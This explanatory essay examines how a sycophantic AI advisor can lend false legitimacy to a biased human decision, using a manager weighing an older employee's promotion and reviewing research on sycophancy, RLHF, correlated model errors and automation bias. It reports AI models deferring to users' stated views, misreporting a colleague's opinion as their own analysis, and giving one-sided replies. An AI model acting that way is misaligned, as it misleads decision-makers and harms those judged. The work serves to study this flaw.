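# Deferential AI advisors and the laundering of human decision-makers' bias

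## AI second opinions and the laundering argument

An AI second opinion is an assessment that someone requests from an AI system after forming their own view. Managers, officials and judges can now get one from a chatbot in seconds, and some of their questions concern other people's jobs, benefits or liberty. Chatbots have a documented tendency to agree with whoever is asking. According to the laundering argument, this agreement can make a biased decision look as though someone has checked it.

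Suppose a manager must decide whether to promote a 58-year-old employee to lead a team. His record is good and she has worked with him for six years, but she is leaning against promoting him. She tells a chatbot that the team is about to move to new software, that he was slow to adopt the last system, and that a younger colleague is keen. She adds that she doubts he is the right person for a period of change, and asks whether that sounds reasonable. The chatbot agrees, writes a few paragraphs about adaptability, and suggests offering him a mentoring role instead. The manager notes in the promotion file that she considered him carefully and "checked with AI", and human resources signs off after reading the note.

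### What a second opinion is for

The practice of seeking second opinions comes from medicine, where a second, independent doctor from the same field reviews a diagnosis or treatment. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* gives roughly that definition. According to Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, the second doctor may confirm the diagnosis, disagree with it, or say that the evidence is too thin to support one. Confirmation raises confidence because two experts have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, while disagreement leads both to re-examine their reasons. This depends on the first doctor sharing all the information, without withholding any in the hope of a particular answer, and on the second taking as much care as if the patient had come to them first.

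Patients often want reassurance from a second opinion as well as correction. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, reviewed 60 publications and found that between 49% and 81% of surveyed patients gave confirmation or reassurance as a motive. They did not always get it, since the second opinion changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases. Human second opinions, like those from a deferential chatbot, are not perfectly independent. In a Dutch interview study that the review covers, cancer and blood specialists avoided reporting small disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

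Kempt and Nagel went on to propose a rule for AI in this role. If a diagnostic system differs too much from the doctor's opinion, the doctor must consult another human; if it confirms the opinion, nobody need do anything more. Agreement therefore carries a great deal of weight, because it ends the inquiry. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary for a medical journal's blog, Kempt and Nagel (2021) also worried that doctors might let the machine go first and fit their own diagnosis to its answer. One remedy they mention is a "merely reactive" system, which would give its opinion only after the doctor had. Going second does no harm when a program works from the scan alone, but a chatbot that goes second may already have the manager's view in the conversation.

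A rubber stamp is a review that approves every decision without examining whether it is justified. The suspicion is that "checked with AI" in the promotion file presents a rubber stamp as a second opinion.

### Bias in the decision-maker

The manager is the decision-maker, the person with authority to decide about someone else. The argument applies even if she isn't malicious. She might dislike older people and know it. More probably, she holds a stereotype without noticing, so she is more likely to remember an employee's slow start with the last system if he is 58 than if he is 30. Or she may be acting out of self-interest, because the employee knows the work better than she does and, as a team leader, would be a rival for her own job.

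Heyer, Schmitz and Weis (2026) looked for the stereotype directly in *Age-based stereotypes in hiring and training*. They separate an economic account, in which employers partly use age as a conscious guide to productivity, from a psychological one, in which the stereotype works without the person's awareness. In a panel of about 3,500 German establishments, people involved in personnel decisions rated how capable and adaptable they thought employees aged 50 and over were. Establishments with more negative ratings had fewer older people among their new hires and gave less training to the older employees they already had. In further checks, the link appeared only in firms with fewer than 100 employees.

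In 2025, AARP, an American membership organisation for older people, surveyed 1,656 people aged 50 and over in the labour force. About 64% had seen or experienced age discrimination at work. A third had encountered the assumption that older employees are less tech savvy, and 24% the assumption that they resist change, which is roughly what the manager typed. Complaints about lost promotions are less common. *The Paradox of Aging at Work*, published in *Generations*, cites a figure of 12% of workers who said an employer had passed them over for promotion because of their age. These figures are self-reported, and employees who lose a promotion seldom see the reasoning behind it.

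### How the leaning reaches the AI

A person's initial leaning is the view they bring to the conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses the term in its experiments on people who talk a choice over with a chatbot. Deference is when an advisor moves toward that leaning because the person has stated it. Sycophancy, a wider fault, is agreement or flattery by an AI system that the evidence does not warrant.

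The manager took the most direct route and said what she thought. Wording seems to matter a good deal here. In TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, the analyst Kashyap Kompella reports a study by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements making the same underlying claim produced 24 percentage points more, and the gap widened as users sounded more certain. *SWAY* (2026) summarises experiments in which first-person phrasing also strengthened the effect.

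But a question can reveal an opinion without stating it. If the manager had asked for the kindest way to tell the employee he is not ready, she would have implied that she was against the promotion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts both implied and explicit beliefs as cues, and notes that a user may also present a cue as a fact.

The choice of facts is the hardest route to spot. The chatbot was told about the old software and the keen colleague, but not about what the employee did well in six years. In a similar example from Kompella, an executive calls a colleague defensive or obstructive and asks how to handle the situation, but the model has no access to the meetings, the history or the executive's own conduct. A scrupulous human adviser who read only such an account might well agree with it too, so this agreement need not involve deference.

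*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' verdicts on a conflict change with the point of view from which it is told, even when the events stay the same. The change does not reliably favour the narrator. In one scenario that the paper tracks across rewordings, 24 of the 26 changed verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 responses to ambiguous social situations and found that 63 used cautious words such as "maybe" but built the whole answer around a single interpretation. A manager could easily mistake this cautious wording for balance.

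### How often managers and officials ask

Surveys of AI at work usually cover whether managers use it and for what, but seldom whether they had already decided before consulting it. The figures below therefore include all kinds of consultation, and the share that were second opinions is unknown.

The highest numbers come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a survey of 1,342 US managers that began in June 2025. About 65% said they used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them, including promotions (77%) and dismissals (64%). ChatGPT was the most common main tool, and 71% of those who managed people with AI trusted it to be fair and unbiased. The law firm Proskauer was wary of these results. Its *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* opens with "if a recent survey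 is to be believed" and points out that most respondents described AI as an aid to their decisions. It adds that employers may not realise how much managers use AI for these decisions.

A later survey found lower AI use. TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* reported in October 2026 that 33% of 1,000 managers polled by the company Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, down from 41% for reviews in a similar survey a year before. The two surveys measured different things, and the actual figure for promotions could be far from either result.

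Judges use AI too, mainly for other purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. More than 60% of them had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use by far was legal research.

One survey is closer to the promotion case, and its results suggest the opposite. The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) reported research by HiBob, which sells personnel software and so has an interest in favorable results. Among human resources staff who used AI to review decisions about people, 57% said it had led them to reconsider someone initially passed over for promotion. Almost three-quarters had used information from AI to challenge a manager's proposal. However,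 these reviewers were often checking someone else's leaning, so they had less reason to present it to the AI as their own.

### The argument in five premises

The laundering argument runs as follows.

1. Bias shapes the decision-maker's initial leaning.
2. The AI bends toward that leaning.
3. The AI's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the leaning is right.
4. The decision-maker treats the agreement as corroboration.
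5. Other people treat the decision as checked, and challenge it less.

The conclusion is that the consultation gives the decision a legitimacy it has not earned.

The metaphor comes from money laundering, which hides where money came from without changing what it can buy. Similarly, the manager's doubt about a 58-year-old man went into the chat as a hunch and came out as several paragraphs on adaptability that didn't mention his age. Philosophers use a related term, agency laundering, for hiding one's own moral responsibility behind a technology or process.

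Premise 3 is the only step that is pure reasoning, and it draws on premise 2. If the chatbot would have endorsed a promotion just as readily, its endorsement of a refusal gives the manager very little information. Parra-Orlandoni (2025), in *The Agreement Trap*, gives a small example from everyday work. She asked an AI assistant which of three options made the most sense, and it warmly agreed with each one. The other premises are claims about how people and machines behave, which researchers can test separately.

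Without premise 1, the argument would still describe a fault, but a milder one, since a fair-minded manager would only end up more confident than she should be. Premise 1 adds that the manager's excess confidence is in a decision that treats someone unfairly. That decision may still be right on the merits, because the employee may really be unsuited to the post and the manager may have been right by luck. The argument disputes only the file's implication that something tested her reasons.

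Either of premises 4 and 5 can also be true without the other. A manager who knows that chatbots flatter might write "checked with AI" anyway, because the phrase persuades human resources. Another might be sincerely reassured by the answer and tell nobody, which would make her more stubborn but leave her colleagues as free to object as before. The legitimacy in the conclusion depends mostly on premise 5, because legitimacy here means the decision's standing with those who could contest it, such as the employee, an appeal panel or a court.

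### The more familiar worry

Most public concern about AI in personnel decisions is that a biased machine will mislead a neutral human, the reverse of the laundering argument. LeaMond, testifying for AARP at a US Senate hearing, warned that software for scanning job applications can use graduation dates or years of experience as proxies for age. Similarly, *BiasLab* (2026) found that chatbots that give advice have consistent leanings on workplace questions such as remote work and employment gaps, and argued that these leanings influence the decisions people make using that advice. In this account, the person starts with an open mind and goes wrong by trusting the output too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

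In the promotion case the bias starts with the manager, so testing the chatbot for its own bias may not catch it. An employer worried about a biased machine can give it pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's age and compare the results. A deferential chatbot might pass that test, treating old and young alike when the question is neutral, and still endorse this manager's doubts when she voices them. Kompella argues that the usual remedy of keeping a human in charge is inadequate when the human has framed the question, chosen the evidence and already knows the answer they want. A model may also both lean against older workers and defer to managers who do the same, in which case neither the model nor the manager is in a position to correct the other.

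## When an AI's agreement counts as evidence

Premises 2 and 3 of the laundering argument both depend on what counts as deferring to the manager's view. In ordinary English, an adviser also "defers" by leaving the choice to someone else, and one who reconsiders after hearing a new fact can look deferential too, but neither is a fault.

### Deferring on the decision and deferring in the assessment

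There are good reasons for a chatbot to leave the decision to the manager. Her employer has authorised her, not the chatbot, to choose team leaders. For a judge or a benefits official, the authority comes from the law. Somebody must also answer for the outcome. The employee can ask the manager for her reasons or appeal to her superior, but he can do neither with a chatbot.

All of this concerns who chooses, and it gives the chatbot no reason to describe the employee's record as weaker than it is. The chatbot could tell the manager that the record favours promoting him, explain why, and add that the choice is hers. Auditors already work with this distinction. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, explains that junior staff have to take the audit partner's comments seriously because the partner directs and reviews their work. But they should change an estimate only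 when someone supplies a new reason, because a comment is not evidence about the client's accounts.

The manager also knows things the chatbot does not. If she mentions that the employee turned down two courses on the new software, the chatbot should lower its estimate of his chances somewhat. *BASIL* (2025) allows for this when measuring sycophancy. It tests whether hearing the user's belief moves a model's probabilities further from those given by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence.

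When an AI changes its answer in response to a challenge, it can correct an error or introduce one. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, exam-style medical cases and then disputed its answers. When its first answer was wrong, it accepted a bare correction 19.6% of the time and a correction with sound reasons 93.5% of the time. Invented reasons overturned 31.2% of its correct answers, compared with 1.2% for a bare assertion. Adding a claim of professional authority had far less effect. A manager who writes fluently about periods of change is supplying reasons, and the model may be unable to distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

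Her bare opinion is a harder case because she has worked with the employee for six years, so her opinion is itself some evidence. An AI aiming only at the most accurate answer might give it weight, but this becomes a problem if she treats the answer as a check on her own. Suppose she is 60% sure that he is wrong for the post, and the AI, having no evidence of its own, adopts her 60%. If she takes this as a separate finding and combines the two, she arrives at 69% without any new evidence. To be useful as a second opinion, the AI has to assess the facts she supplies without adding in her verdict, or else tell her how much of its answer came from her.

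Neither the manager's authority nor her knowledge justifies changing the assessment to please her, and neither does politeness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can validate or praise a user without changing its underlying judgment. The tone of a reply is therefore a poor guide to deference, since even a dry answer may just repeat the manager's view.

### What agreement is worth

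A simple model shows how much deference weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose the AI agrees automatically with probability d, and otherwise makes a real assessment that is correct with probability q. If the manager's leaning is right, the AI agrees either automatically or because it judged correctly, with a total probability of d + (1 − d)q. If her leaning is wrong, it agrees either automatically or by mistake, with a total probability of d + (1 − d)(1 − q).

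Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable agreement is when she is right than when she is wrong:

likelihood ratio of agreement = (d + (1 − d)q) / (d + (1 − d)(1 − q))

To apply it, she converts her belief into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. A 60% belief means odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. If the AI never defers and is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4, so her odds rise to 6 and her belief to about 86%. The table keeps q at 0.8 and varies d.

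| Automatic agreement (d) | AI agrees if she is right | AI agrees if she is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Her 60% belief after agreement | Her 60% belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 62% | 27% |

This supports premise 3, but as a matter of degree. An AI's agreement still provides some evidence if the AI defers half the time, and it provides none only if the AI always defers (d = 1).

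The last column may be surprising. Disagreement has a likelihood ratio of (1 − d)(1 − q) / ((1 − d)q), and the (1 − d) cancels, leaving one quarter at every value of d below 1. An AI that sometimes agrees automatically never disagrees automatically, so each objection comes from a real assessment. Objections do become rarer. If her leanings are right 60% of the time, the AI objects in 44 of 100 consultations when d is 0 and in about 4 when d is 0.9. A manager who meets an objection from a notorious flatterer should take it as seriously as one from a blunt colleague. (This assumes that the AI has no habit of objecting for show, which a developer could create by training too hard against sycophancy.)

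If d is 0.5 but the manager assumes it is 0, the AI agrees with her in 78 of 100 such decisions, and she is right in 54 of those 78, or 69%. She believes the figure is 86%, so she expects to be right in 67. Her average confidence over all 100 decisions, including those where the AI disagrees, rises from 60% to 73%. If she allowed correctly for d, it would stay at 60%.

She may still decide better with the AI than alone. If she reverses her view whenever it objects, she is right in 70 of the 100 decisions instead of 60. A sycophantic adviser can therefore be informative on balance. Consistent with this, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model moved people away from their initial leanings on average. The harm comes when the AI agrees with her. If she thought she had a 69% chance of being right, she might well read the employee's file again, but at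 86% she would probably close it.

Others have reached similar results with richer models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an AI that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. A perfectly rational user who mistakes these examples for a fair sample grows more confident in the hypothesis with each one but learns nothing about the world.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds. In each round the chatbot either reported a fact at random or, with a fixed probability, chose whatever would best support the opinion the user had just expressed. Rational users almost never became 99% sure of something false with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always validated them. Allowing the chatbot to report only true facts reduced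 the problem without removing it, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but when the chatbot validated them between 10% and 50% of the time, they still went wrong more often than with an impartial one. Above 50%, they could spot the flattery more easily. The manager asked only one question, so a spiral is unlikely. But an AI can also select which true facts to mention in a single reply, so several paragraphs on adaptability could be one-sided without containing anything false.

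### How far current models defer

The value of d varies between models and between requests. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models shown a user's unsupported opinion agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that models doing diagnosis adopted a patient's mistaken belief in 23.2% of cases after three turns of pressure. The two tests are too different to show a trend. In the diagnosis test, the rate rose to 32.1% when the mistake was close to the correct answer, which matters here because a manager's doubts about an employee are usually plausible.

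Wang's October 2026 experiment is closer to office life. Each model played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for bills that customers might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The model gave an estimate, then received a message saying, without reasons, that a colleague thought it too high or too low. Wang ran 12 settings, using models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families, and measured each change in the estimate as a share of the gap between the company's figure and the team's.

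A challenge from the partner in charge changed some estimates in every setting. In nine of the 12 settings, it moved the average estimate significantly more than a neutral request to confirm the estimate did. Compared with that request, the challenge moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by an extra 24% of the gap and those of Gemma 4, with its reasoning mode on, by an extra 67%. The extra movement for GPT-6 Astra was about 1%, which could be chance. In nearly all the settings, the estimates had also moved when the company supplied supporting documents, as they should have.

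The models did not give way to everybody. When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, none of the GPT-6 models lowered it in any trial, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. When GPT-6 and Opus did move, it was almost always toward the more cautious figure, whoever was speaking. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the answer from people without one. This is less reassuring in the promotion case, because a manager who sees the employee as a rival has a stake but is unlikely to tell the model about it.

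When a model did revise its estimate, it usually derived the new figure afresh from the case materials and did not mention the colleague. Anyone reading the file would see the colleague's opinion presented as the model's own analysis. In Wang's words, "the two checks collapse into one". This is very close to what the laundering argument alleges, but the cases have no correct answer, so the experiment measures how much the estimates moved, not how accurate they were. The models had also given an estimate before they received the colleague's view, whereas the manager's chatbot was given her view at the start.

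Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested factual judgments. They took 349 propositions, such as the claim that daily social media use makes adolescents more anxious and depressed by a stated amount, and wrote 32 prompts about each, some credulous and some sceptical. They discarded prompts that contained new evidence. Other AI models then estimated how much belief each prompt and each reply expressed, and the score is the slope of one on the other:

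log-odds of the reply's belief = a + b × log-odds of the user's belief

Here a is a baseline for each proposition, and the score is the average of b over the propositions, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the user's attitude makes no difference on average. A score of 20 means that the reply shifts about a fifth as far as the user's attitude does.

In August 2026, scores for the leading models in ordinary conversation ranged from +1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to +28 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored +7. A model with a score of +28 that expresses 50% belief in a claim to a neutral user would express about 65% to a user who seems 90% convinced. On this evidence, premise 2 is true of some models and barely true of others, at least when people ask factual questions.

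Botas and colleagues also gave the models tasks, keeping only those where accuracy clearly matters. In one example from *Pander Score*, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. Every model scored higher on these tasks than in conversation, with Claude Fable 5 rising to +19 and GLM-5.2 to +70, enough to turn the neutral 50% into 82%. So the manager might get an honest answer if she asked whether the employee was ready, and a much more compliant one if she asked for a note explaining why he wasn't. A model can complete such a task and still be candid. When asked for signage containing an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the text and corrected the number.

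### Why training produces deference

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate curated examples of good answers, and then, in many cases, to give answers people approve of. In this third stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. If people somewhat prefer answers that take their side, that is enough for this process to produce a chatbot that flatters them, even if nobody wants one.

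In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave objective advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did.

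*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when approval training, technically called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes deference worse. In the paper's model, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

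Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, agreeing answers earn one point more than corrections, and β is 2. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4 and grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, so the chatbot ends up agreeing 65% of the time. A chatbot that was initially almost certain of the facts would change very little. The facts rarely settle who deserves a promotion, so promotion decisions are vulnerable to this shift.

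The same mechanism can also reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing with the user's error scored higher than correcting it. On the others, correcting it scored higher, and selecting answers by reward made the chatbot less sycophantic.

Approval training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three tests. Approval training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. After training to imitate examples, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after approval training. These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently. Still, a developer who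 corrects only the approval stage could leave most of the deference in place.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons between answers and found only a weak preference for the more agreeable answer, often strongest where the user was right. A chatbot trained on such data could still become too agreeable if it learns that agreement earns approval but not when it does. A more worrying effect appeared after training, when placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An office assistant that keeps notes on the manager might therefore defer to her more than a chatbot that knows nothing about her would.

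### When the AI and the manager share a bias

An AI that doesn't defer can still be a poor check. Suppose the manager never reveals her opinion, but the AI has learned from its training text to assume that older people struggle with new technology. Its assessment is independent, because it would be the same whatever she thought. But its mistakes tend to coincide with hers, which statisticians call correlated error.

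The same arithmetic applies when the AI is misled by the same stereotype as she is. Suppose the AI still agrees 80% of the time when her leaning is right, but a stereotype that has misled her also misleads the AI 60% of the time, instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio of agreement is now 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, so her 60% belief should rise only to 67%. Disagreement also becomes weaker evidence, which deference alone does not cause. It should lower her belief to 43% rather than 27%. An employer who gave the AI the same case twice, with opposite leanings attached, would find no deference and might wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

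Models have biases that no user has prompted. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that when models scored job candidates from their résumés, race consistently affected the scores. When the models worked from evaluative summaries instead, changing the name on an otherwise identical application still changed the score, but did not consistently favor any group. These random changes are unfair to individuals, but they would not match a manager's stereotype. The AI's agreement is misleading in the way just described only if its bias is consistent and in the same direction as hers.

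Bias can also affect whom a model defers to. Zhu and colleagues attributed the same wrong medical answer to physicians from different countries. GPT-4o followed it in 10.9% of cases when the physician was from the United States and in 8.4% when the physician was from Cameroon. In principle, a model could agree more with one manager than with another because of who they are, even if both had the same doubts about the same employee.

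Asking several chatbots helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. This makes the ten equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges under the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation.

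The result is more extreme in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

These studies compare models with one another, so they do not measure how often a model shares a particular manager's mistakes. They do show that systems built by competing companies can make the same mistakes without deferring to anyone. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. Agreement among three chatbots may therefore give a manager little more evidence than the opinion of one.

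## Automation bias, confirmation bias and selective adherence

Premise 4 of the laundering argument is that the decision-maker treats the AI's agreement as corroboration. Psychologists studied how people respond to automated advice long before chatbots existed, mostly using systems whose recommendations are fixed before anyone sees them. A risk score or a ranked list of candidates does not change if the manager sounds doubtful. Because such systems cannot defer, experiments with them test the human half of the argument on its own.

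### What each bias predicts

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The idea comes largely from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested whether people would believe an automated aid or other indicators when the two conflicted. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

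Confirmation bias is the tendency, with or without AI, to seek, accept and weigh information in favour of what one already believes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) cites a study in which 13% of psychiatrists, after forming a first diagnosis, looked mainly for information that supported it. They were more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. A counterpart to this bias occurs when people dismiss an AI's advice without due consideration because it contradicts their intuition. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* calls this rejection bias.

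Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it matches one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, developed the idea for officials who use algorithms, partly from research on American criminal courts. One study they cite followed judges in Kentucky, which made pretrial risk scores mandatory in 2011. The judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

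For the manager who is leaning against promoting a 58-year-old, the three biases predict different things.

| Bias | The AI agrees with her | The AI disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She keeps her view and stops looking for other evidence | She gives up her view and follows the AI |
| Confirmation bias | She accepts the advice and grows more confident | She finds fault with the advice and keeps her view |
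| Selective adherence | She accepts advice against promotion more readily than she would for a 30-year-old | She overrides advice in favour of promotion more readily than she would for a 30-year-old |

Automation bias can't explain laundering by itself. A manager with automation bias adopts the AI's recommendation, so a sound recommendation to promote the employee would lead her to promote him. In the laundering argument, the AI's recommendation already reflects the manager's view, so following it leaves her view unchanged. Automation bias might explain why she stops examining the case once the AI's recommendation matches her view, but not why she was against him or why she would resist a recommendation that favored him.

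Confirmation bias fits much better. A deferential AI never objects by default, so its objections are stronger evidence than its agreement, but confirmation bias leads her to give them less weight.

Keeping one's view despite contrary advice isn't always a bias. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as relying on an AI when it is correct and disregarding it when it is incorrect. A manager with good evidence of her own may be right to disregard the AI's advice, so it is hard to tell from a single decision whether she is biased. Experimenters look for bias by varying one thing at a time, such as the source of the advice or the name of the person it concerns.

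### Dutch school boards and a low score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to act as board members of a Dutch secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the school could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from human resources and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The instructions described the score as 95% accurate. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced it, and the others were told that consultants had. The lowest score, a 4, never went to the teacher with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

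Most participants believed the written evaluation over the score. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they defined as trusting an algorithm more than a human giving the same advice. Because the score was said to be 95% accurate, participants arguably relied on it too little.

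The second study also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. In one version, all three teachers had typically Dutch surnames. In the other, the lowest-scoring teacher was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had that name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This is the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted, but the result is borderline. It is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which they justify on the grounds that they registered the prediction in advance, but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.08).

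They had also expected the effect to be stronger for algorithms, because an apparently neutral score could "give permission" to people to act on their prejudices. This is very close to the laundering argument, but the data did not support it. With advice from consultants, 12.9% of participants dismissed the teacher called El Amrani and 6.2% the one with a Dutch name. With advice from the algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The gap is mostly in the human-expert group, though the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The study detected no difference between the effects of human and algorithmic advice.

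Another difficulty is that the teacher called El Amrani always had the lowest score, and no participant saw her with a good score or no score. Some of those who dismissed her might have done so because of her name, whatever her score. That would still be discrimination, but the score would not have caused it.

The third study repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, and the results changed direction. Only 4.8% followed the low score when it came from an algorithm, compared with 8.6% when it came from consultants. The civil servants were also less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher if she had the Moroccan surname (5.0%) than if she had a Dutch one (8.3%).

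Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favor the childcare benefits scandal as the explanation. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor to select benefit claims for manual checks, and officials wrongly accused large numbers of families, many with dual nationality, of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Consistent with this explanation, the distrust of algorithmic advice was smaller and no longer significant among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms (6.9% against 8.8%).

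The result for the teacher's name is harder to interpret. The civil servants may have become more alert to discrimination, or they may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge the second possibility but think the first is more plausible. If they are right, a well-publicised failure can suppress selective adherence, at least for a while.

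### Advice that matches a professional's first judgment

The school board members had no history with the teachers, but the manager has six years of experience with the employee and considers herself a good judge of him. She is therefore more like a professional who already has an instinct about the case.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and chose one of two places to go to help cut them off. A mock AI recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would instinctively favour. For example, officers expect suspects to drive for the motorway after a cash machine robbery. The recommendation matched this instinct in some cases and contradicted it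 in others, and sometimes came with a one-sentence explanation.

Officers trusted recommendations that matched their intuition more, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no detectable difference. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. Selten and colleagues did not test directly whether a match made officers more likely to follow the AI. If a match has an effect only through trust, a rough estimate from their figures is that it raises an average officer's chance of following the AI from about 57% to 59%. In their summary for practitioners, they write that AI systems "do not overturn intuitive professional judgments", which is a much stronger claim than this estimate supports. Officers' average trust was nearly 5 out of 7 even for recommendations that went against their instincts.

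Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found the same pattern in mental health. They gave professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients and assessments from a mock AI. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept a recommendation that matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. Experience may therefore make the problem worse, because the manager who feels she knows her staff best would be the quickest to dismiss an objection.

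Accepting advice that matches one's own view does harm only if the view is wrong. This happens in false confirmation, when a person and an AI make the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues take the term from a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

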